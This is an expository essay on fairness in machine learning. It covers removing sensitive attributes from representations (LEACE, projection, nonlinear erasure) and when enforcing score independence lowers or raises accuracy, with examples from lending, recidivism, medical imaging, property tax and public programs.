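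Giving every group the same average representation is necessary and sufficient to prevent linear classifiers from recovering the sensitive attribute. A linear score's average in a group depends only on that group's average representation, so if the averages match, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess under the usual convex losses. For scores, matching averages guarantee only weak demographic parity, meaning that every group has the same average score.

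### What nonlinear probes still find

If *x*₂ in the example had a variance of 1 in one group and 3 in the other, LEACE would make the same edit. A probe that used the distance of *x*₂ from zero could then identify the group correctly 63 percent of the time.

Ravfogel and colleagues found a much larger leak in word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They labeled words as male or female according to their position between "he" and "she", and a linear classifier initially identified the labels perfectly. After 35 rounds of projection, its accuracy fell to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still reached 85.0 percent. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so the researchers would have missed the leak if they had used only that classifier.

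*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LEACE on features from four image networks, using 85 pairs of CelebA labels. On the data used to fit the erasure, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the mathematics of LEACE guarantees. On new photographs, linear probes reached 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks 0.86 to 0.90.

### What linear erasure costs on text

Both methods were tested on the same collection of roughly 400,000 online biographies. The task is to predict which of 28 professions a person has, and the sensitive attribute is gender. The gap below is the root mean square, across professions, of the difference between men's and women's true positive rates.

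| Method and text representation | Accuracy | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds of projection, word counts | 78.2% → 80.1% | 20.3 → 12.4 |
| 150 rounds, summed word vectors | 78.1% → 73.0% | 18.4 → 8.9 |
| 300 rounds, BERT language model | 80.9% → 75.2% | 18.4 → 9.5 |
| LEACE, BERT language model | 79.3% → 77.3% | 19.8 → 8.4 |

Repeated projection probably loses accuracy partly because it removes many directions from the representation. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection prevents linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds of projection do, and changes the rest of the representation less.

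The loss grows when the attribute and the outcome are strongly linked. Ravfogel and colleagues varied the share of positive tweets written by Black authors, again using dialect as a proxy for race. Projection lowered accuracy from 76 to 75 percent when that share was 50 percent, and from 84 to 67 percent when it was 80 percent. Losing race as a clue can't easily explain the larger drop, since the classifier in the 50 percent case reached 75 percent accuracy without help from race. The projection must also have removed useful information about sentiment.

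Erasure harms performance far more when the task depends on the erased information. *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA language model. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions had no visible effect.

### Newer methods for language models

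Since 2025, researchers have come closer to hiding attributes from nonlinear probes. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects the representation onto a chosen number of dimensions. In some configurations, its probes recovered the attribute with only near-random accuracy. Keeping fewer dimensions made the attribute harder to recover, but it also risks losing information needed for the task.

Avitan and colleagues tried a more selective approach on 13 language models. Their best version first equalizes the group averages with LEACE, then removes the largest difference in the groups' covariances, the kind of difference LEACE left in place in the two-feature example. It then repeatedly trains a neural probe and edits the representation to mislead the probe, keeping each edit close to representations that real text produces. With the same limit on damage to other information, this version left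 less of the attribute recoverable than the strongest earlier method did.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an autoencoder with an HSIC penalty and, like Louizos and colleagues, give the attribute separately to the decoder, which reconstructs the input. On the biographies, new probes identified gender with 54.3 to 56.8 percent accuracy, compared with 53.7 percent for always guessing the larger group. Profession could still be predicted with 73.3 to 75.4 percent accuracy. BERT reached 79 to 81 percent before erasure in the older studies, which suggests a loss of roughly five points, though the setups may differ.

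Simai and colleagues prove that a representation loses only the attribute if it is independent of the attribute and the decoder can still reconstruct the input perfectly. The proof assumes that everything else in the input is independent of the attribute. Biographies violate this assumption because men and women are unevenly distributed across professions. In a simulation, small violations did only slight damage. The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach independence, so probes are still necessary.

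### When the outcome gives the attribute away

A probe's result is harder to interpret when the outcome predicts the attribute. He et al. studied 19,237 chest X-rays, using classifiers meant to detect a collapsed lung while hiding the presence of a chest tube, which is a sign of earlier treatment. The lung had collapsed in 88 percent of the images with a tube and 11 percent of those without one. Someone who knew only the diagnosis could therefore predict the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

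After LEACE, an attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. The features therefore still reveal something about the tube beyond the diagnosis. A hospital could miss this if it only compared the best attack's overall AUROC of 0.804 with 0.886.

LEACE also lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. It forces images with and without a tube to have the same average score, even though a collapsed lung appears in most images with a tube and in a minority of those without. The AUROC of a small neural network fell by only 0.021, because the network could use nonlinear signals that LEACE left in place. He and colleagues also tried equalizing the averages separately within each diagnosis, which is a linear form of class-conditional invariance. The linear classifier then kept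 an AUROC of 0.865, and the leak among patients with the same diagnosis was no larger.

This check is needed even when both groups have the same base rate, because hiding the attribute still does not guarantee equalized odds, contrary to what Elazar and Goldberg argue. Suppose half of each group's tweets are positive, and a score is 1 for one group's positive tweets and the other group's negative tweets, and 0 for the rest. The score has the same distribution in both groups, but the true positive rate is 100 percent in one group and zero in the other.

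### Sharing a representation or using a score

A lender that uses a representation only to produce its own score can compare the groups' score distributions directly, without probing the representation for the attribute. A representation can leak the attribute and still produce a score that is independent of it, and the X-ray models of Parikh and colleagues came close to doing this. In the experiments of Cerrato and colleagues, methods that leaked the attribute offered about the same balance between accuracy and the average demographic parity gap as methods that hid it. Elazar and Goldberg did not report score distributions for their adversarial models, so their results don't show how much making scores independent would reduce accuracy on tweets.

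Leakage matters more if other people will reuse the representation. Chouldechova and Roth warn that recipients may recover the attribute if their models are more powerful than those used to hide it. Recipients can also bring back unequal treatment without trying to identify anyone's group. In the BERT experiment with LEACE, retraining the profession classifier on the erased representation raised accuracy from 77.3 to 78.1 percent. But the gap in true positive rates rose from 8.4 to 15.8 points, most of the way back to the original 19.8.

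## When does independence cost nothing or improve accuracy?

Making a score independent of a sensitive attribute limits the information it can contain, so on data that resemble the training data, it cannot predict the recorded outcome better than the best unconstrained score. Independence can still improve accuracy if the records misstate the outcome, or if the relationship between the attribute and the outcome is different where the model will be used. An independent score can also match or outperform a weak unconstrained model, but any gain then comes from better modeling rather than from independence.

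### When the records are biased

Suppose both of the lender's groups really repay as Group 1 does, but the records list a quarter of Group 2's repayers as defaulters.

| True chance of repaying | Applicants in each group | Recorded repayers, Group 1 | Recorded repayers, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 24 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 3 |

A model that learns each group's recorded rates gives the middle row a score of 0.6 in Group 1 but 0.45 in Group 2. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 80 people in Group 1 and 40 in Group 2. Score transport gives the middle row 0.525 in both groups, so the lender approves 80 people in each. Accuracy measured against the records falls from 67.5 to 65.5 percent, but accuracy measured against who really repays rises from 68 to 72 percent.

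### Re-arrest as a measure of re-offending

Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, argue that re-arrest is a biased record of this kind. They cite evidence that US police stop and search African Americans disproportionately. Police also arrest African American drug users at several times the rate of white drug users, although public health researchers estimate that the two populations use drugs at roughly the same rate. Since nobody can measure exactly how much re-offending differs by race, Johndrow and Lum assume that it does not. They reject equal error rates and equal predictive values as goals because both are calculated as if re-arrest accurately recorded re-offending. Their own goal, score independence, still assumes that re-arrest is a fair measure among people of the same race.

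They applied the idea to the Broward County data by changing the model's inputs. The inputs were age, the number of prior offenses, three counts of juvenile charges, and sex, and the procedure adjusts them one after another:

1. Find the defendant's rank by age within their racial group, and replace their age with the age at that rank among all defendants.
2. Find the rank of their prior offenses among people of the same race and adjusted age, and replace the number with the one at that rank among all defendants.
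3. Continue through the list, each time comparing the defendant with people who match on race and on every input already adjusted.

Few defendants match on everything, so regression models estimate most of these ranks.

Adjusting each input separately would not be enough. Suppose half of each racial group is young and half has prior offenses, but the offenders are all young in one group and all old in the other. Race could then be determined exactly from the two inputs together, even though neither is informative about it alone.

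The method is awkward because it requires a new defendant's race and breaks ties at random. If many people have no juvenile charges, random tie-breaking can assign one of them a charge that is not on their record. Johndrow and Lum averaged over 50 randomly adjusted data sets to limit the effect of this randomness on individual predictions.

A random forest trained on the original inputs, without race, predicted re-arrest with an AUROC of 0.72. It reached 0.71 when trained on the adjusted inputs, and the score distributions for the racial groups then nearly coincided. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.5, before and after the adjustment. Negative predictive value is the share of people predicted to avoid re-arrest who did avoid it.

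| | African American | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% → 67% | 68% → 68% | 67% → 70% |
| False positive rate | 24% → 18% | 13% → 22% | 12% → 19% |
| Positive predictive value | 71% → 75% | 67% → 63% | 66% → 65% |
| Negative predictive value | 64% → 63% | 68% → 71% | 68% → 72% |

The range of false positive rates shrank from 12 points to 4, while the range of positive predictive values grew from 5 points to 12. If re-arrest is an accurate measure, the wider range of predictive values means that the adjusted model underestimates the risk of African American defendants. If police arrest them more readily for the same conduct, the groups could have equal risk despite these figures. The small loss of AUROC doesn't show which is true, because AUROC here also measures how well the model predicts re-arrest. Johndrow and Lum say that such a measure is not well motivated when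 the outcome is biased.

### Which biases can parity correct?

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies whether a fairness constraint can help a developer with biased training data find the classifier that is most accurate on the true outcomes. In the paper's model, the best classifier approves the same share of each group and makes errors at the same rate *η* in both. Some of the disadvantaged group's positive cases may be missing from the training data or mislabeled as negative.

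Requiring equal true positive rates recovers the best classifier under either kind of bias, or both together, if the errors are not too frequent and the disadvantaged group is not too large. For example, it does so under any amount of either bias if that group makes up at most a third of the population and *η* is below a quarter. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other data distributions, provided that the most accurate classifier is itself fair and robust.

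Demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier when positive cases are missing from the training data. Suppose two groups have 100 members each, half of each group would repay a loan, and a lender can identify the repayers perfectly. If 25 of Group 2's repayers are missing from the data, the perfect classifier approves half of Group 1 but only a third of Group 2 (25 of the remaining 75 people), so it violates parity on these data.

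Blum and Stangl say that parity also fails when the only problem is mislabeling, but their own model implies otherwise. Mislabeling changes neither who is in the data nor their inputs, so the best classifier still approves equal shares of both groups. Let *r* be the disadvantaged group's share of the population and *ν* the share of its positive cases that the records list as negative. Parity then recovers the best classifier if

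(1 − *η*)(1 − *rν*) > 1/2.

The left side is the share of people approved by the best classifier, across both groups, who are recorded as positive. If that share is above half, approving them all still looks worthwhile. With two equally large groups and an error rate of 20 percent, parity would work even if the records mislabeled almost three quarters of the disadvantaged group's positive cases. Blum and Stangl derive the same condition for equal true positive rates under mislabeling.

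*How to be fair?* (2024) draws the same distinction to explain simulations by Michael Wick and colleagues, who argued that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is a false notion. They added increasing amounts of each bias to data and scored models on both the fair and the biased versions. A model's parity gap is the same on both versions under label bias, but it can differ under selection bias, which removes people from the data, so a developer who enforces parity on the biased data may be correcting the wrong gap.

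Blum and Stangl assume that the groups' true base rates are equal, which partly presupposes the conclusion that parity does not reduce accuracy. Evidence from real outcomes is rare. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used a data set of 856 students that contains both their actual school results and other people's predictions of those results. They trained models using the predictions as labels. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against these predictions but more accurate when tested against the actual results. The methods with the best apparent trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the actual results. The data set is small, and guesses about students may be more biased than the records most institutions use, but the study shows that the reversal can occur outside a simulation.

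### Can a developer tell whether the records are biased?

The usual objection is that this argument assumes the bias it is meant to correct. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning (2019)* proposes a correction based on an unbiased version of the outcome, but acknowledges that developers generally have no access to one.

The lender's records would look exactly the same if a quarter of the repayers in Group 2 had really defaulted. Independence would then lower true accuracy from 67.5 to 65.5 percent instead of raising it from 68 to 72 percent. No analysis of the records alone can distinguish the two cases. The records might also overstate a real difference between the groups, in which case full independence would overcorrect.

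A developer therefore needs a second measure of the outcome that does not share the suspected bias. Surveys of drug use can be used to check drug arrest data, though they provide little information about burglary. An employer who distrusts performance reviews could ask assessors to grade work samples without knowing who produced them.

The check can require fairly little data, because only people whose decisions differ between the two models affect the comparison. In the lender's case, these are the 40 people in the middle row of Group 2. If the independent model is right about 60 percent of such people, a random sample of roughly 200 of them gives an 80 percent chance of showing that it is more accurate than the unconstrained model. A lender would have to make loans to everyone in the sample, whichever model approved them, to see who repays.

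### When the link differs where the model is used

An attribute may help a model during training but make its predictions worse later. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tried to establish when removing the attribute from a representation can help. They divided the features of an image into those caused by the disease and those caused by the attribute. In a photograph of a skin lesion, for example, skin color is one of the features caused by the attribute.

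They call removal "effective" if it eliminates information about the attribute that an ordinary model would have encoded. They call it "harmless" if the new representation keeps everything in the image that helps predict the outcome in the test data. Their argument that removal cannot be both when the test data resemble the training data has three steps:

1. A well-trained ordinary model encodes the attribute's features only if they help predict the outcome in the training data. Removal can therefore be effective only if they help there.
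2. Removal can be harmless only if those features do not help in the test data.
3. If the two data sets have the same distribution, the features cannot help in one and not in the other.

The first two steps are too strong. Real networks encode attributes they hardly need, as Parikh and colleagues found when they tested whether an ordinary edema model encoded patients' sex.

An independent representation can still use the attribute's features, contrary to the assumption in the second step. Suppose a shadow on the left lung indicates disease in men but is normal in women, while a shadow on the right lung indicates disease in women but is normal in men. The network then needs the patient's sex to compute the diagnosis. But if the disease is equally common in both sexes, a representation containing only the diagnosis is independent of sex and loses no accuracy.

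The argument still supports the narrower conclusion that removing the attribute can at best match the most accurate model when the test data resemble the training data. An apparent improvement must come from a better choice of model, easier training or chance.

### Removal under three kinds of shift

Jones and colleagues tested removing information about sensitive attributes on two chest X-ray data sets, two of skin images and one of retinal photographs, with 11 combinations of data set and attribute. Across 660 training runs, they compared ordinary training with two adversarial methods, Learning Not to Learn and a class-conditional method. They trained on the original data and on three altered versions, in which they deleted half of one group's positive cases, labeled half of them as negative, or blurred half of their images. They did not alter the test images.

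Learning Not to Learn lowered accuracy or left it about the same in every combination when trained on the original data. When trained on the blurred images, it improved accuracy for the affected group if a network could easily tell the groups apart. It helped little after the deletions or the mislabeling. When the groups were hard to tell apart, it reduced accuracy for both, possibly because the faint signs of the attribute were mixed up with signs of disease. The class-conditional method followed the same pattern.

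The mislabeling result is a reason for caution about the theory of biased records. Parity should be able to correct this kind of mislabeling, but the adversarial method mostly failed to do so. Jones and colleagues judged removal by the adversary's own accuracy, which other experiments have shown to be a weak test, so the method may not have removed the attribute. They also acknowledge that the altered data may not represent real biases well.

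### Sex as a shortcut for pneumonia

Enforcing independence can also make a classifier replace one shortcut with its opposite. *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, by Maggie Makar and Alexander D'Amour, reports an experiment on 21,232 CheXpert X-rays of patients with either pneumonia or no findings. In the training data, 90 percent of the pneumonia patients were women and 90 percent of the healthy patients were men. About 79 percent of the women and 5 percent of the men had pneumonia. Makar and D'Amour tested the models on six sets of images in which the link between sex and pneumonia ranged from slightly stronger than in training to fully reversed.

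They compared an ordinary network with three that used a maximum mean discrepancy penalty:

- An independence penalty made the representations of men and women similar overall.
- A class-conditional penalty made them similar among patients with the same diagnosis.
- A weighted penalty first reweighted the patients so that sex and pneumonia were unrelated, then made the representations of men and women similar.

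In the weighted version, each patient's weight is the frequency their combination of sex and diagnosis would have if the two were unrelated, divided by its actual frequency. A man with pneumonia gets a weight of 6.6, because men with pneumonia make up 3 percent of the training data instead of the expected 19.8 percent. A woman with pneumonia gets a weight of 0.38.

The ordinary network had the highest AUROC on images like its training data, but its performance fell quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened and reversed. The network with the independence penalty still relied on sex, but in the opposite direction. To give men and women similar scores when 79 percent of the women were ill, it had to treat being a woman as evidence against pneumonia. It had a smaller parity gap than the network with the weighted penalty, but its performance was less stable. The network with the weighted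 penalty performed best on the images least like the training data, but had a lower AUROC on images like the training data.

Makar and D'Amour also show that class-conditional invariance suits this kind of shift, because the average loss then stays the same when the share of women among the sick changes. The best model with this stability satisfies score independence when disease and sex are unrelated, but not otherwise. Independence therefore doesn't reduce accuracy in a hospital where men and women have equal disease rates. But to get such a model from skewed data, the developer should impose independence after the reweighting.

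The result assumes that the disease and the patient's sex both affect the image, that neither causes the other, and that the signs of disease can be separated from those of sex. It may not hold for a disease that looks different in men and women. Veitch and colleagues showed that when inputs such as environmental exposures cause the disease, independence can be the right requirement even without reweighting.

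A hospital can check for such a shift most directly by labeling a sample of its own patients, comparing disease rates by group with those in the training data, and testing both models on the sample. Without such data, it can apply Makar and D'Amour's weights to the original test set to simulate a weaker or reversed link. If the unconstrained model's AUROC stays steady, the model is probably not using sex as a shortcut, and removing sex would help little. The simulation assumes that sick patients of each sex look the same in both places, as do healthy patients, so it would miss a difference in image quality, the one kind of shift for which Jones and colleagues found a benefit.

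### When the unconstrained model was weak

Comparing an independent model only with the model it replaces can hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose a hospital replaces a model that is 74 percent accurate with an independent one that is 77 percent accurate. The hospital gains three points, but if a new model without the independence constraint would have been 80 percent accurate, the constraint still lowered accuracy by three points.

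Property taxes show how much room for improvement a model in use can have. US counties tax homeowners based on estimates of what their homes are worth. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) examined these estimates using 26 million sales in 2,844 counties, and measured fairness by whether a county overvalues cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Many estimates rest on little information about each home, and only 16 percent of assessors' offices in a 2019 survey used automated valuation models. If a county can't distinguish a home worth $100,000 from one worth $300,000 and values both at $200,000, the owner of the cheaper home pays tax on twice its value. Information that distinguishes the two homes improves both accuracy and fairness.

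Smith and colleagues compared simple models that used three property characteristics with models that used up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. In a second test, they added census data about neighborhoods to the counties' existing valuations. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those.

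These results have little bearing on score independence, because perfectly accurate valuations are fair by this measure, while perfectly accurate scores violate independence whenever base rates differ. To make valuations independent of a neighborhood's racial makeup, the county would have to misvalue homes deliberately. Using census data lowered the average valuation in neighborhoods where more than about 30 percent of residents were Black, and tended to raise it elsewhere. Since Black Americans are more likely to own cheaper homes, this improvement probably moved valuations further from independence.

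Greater accuracy does not always improve this kind of fairness. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their valuations four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Correcting overvaluations of the expensive homes makes the estimates more accurate but can shift the tax burden toward cheaper homes. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that sale prices may also be biased measures of value, because buyers and appraisers undervalue homes in majority-Black neighborhoods.

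### When candidates near the cutoff are almost equal

A fairness constraint can be cheap even when the unconstrained model is strong. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programs that could help only a limited number of people or projects:

| Program | Selected | Groups compared |
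|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail, Kansas | 500 people | Racial and ethnic groups |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Properties at highest risk | Richer and poorer neighborhoods |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 students | Students over the usual age for their grade and others |
| Help for school projects at risk of going unfunded, United States | 1,000 projects | Schools with more and less poverty |

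The researchers chose a separate threshold for each group so that the programs would reach the same share of people in need in every group, which equalizes true positive rates. They set the thresholds on data from one period and tested them on data from a later one. Before the adjustment, the Kansas model reached a 50 percent larger share of white people in need than of others in need, and the disparity in El Salvador was as high as 250 percent. The adjustment substantially reduced these disparities and changed positive predictive value by less than one percentage point in every program.

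Rodolfa and colleagues searched over many kinds of model, so a weak baseline is not the obvious explanation. They suggest that the limited number of places matters, as does having models that predict about equally well in each group. Suppose the last 50 people selected in one group each have a 50 percent chance of returning to jail, and the next 50 candidates in the other group each have a 48 percent chance. Giving those 50 places to the second group loses one correct selection on average, which lowers positive predictive value across 500 places by 0.2 percentage points.

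Score independence could reduce accuracy more because it requires selecting the same share of each group, even if one group has more people in need. The study did not test this. A program can estimate the loss in accuracy by comparing the predicted probabilities of the people it would drop with those of the people it would add.

A developer can check whether the unconstrained baseline was weak by improving it with the same inputs, data and search effort used for the independent model. If the independent model still predicts the recorded outcome better on similar data, the search for an unconstrained model probably missed a better one. Cruz and Hardt's unprocessing test is another check. If choosing new thresholds for accuracy alone makes the independent model's decisions more accurate, the constraint was reducing accuracy, even though the model outperformed the baseline.

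A loss of zero can also result from how researchers measure fairness. On a census task with more than 1.1 million records, Defrance and colleagues found that one penalty method met every limit they set on differences in average scores between groups while keeping the unconstrained model's AUROC of 0.812. But squeezing all scores toward the same number would also bring the averages together without changing the ranking or AUROC, and the groups' approval rates could still differ.
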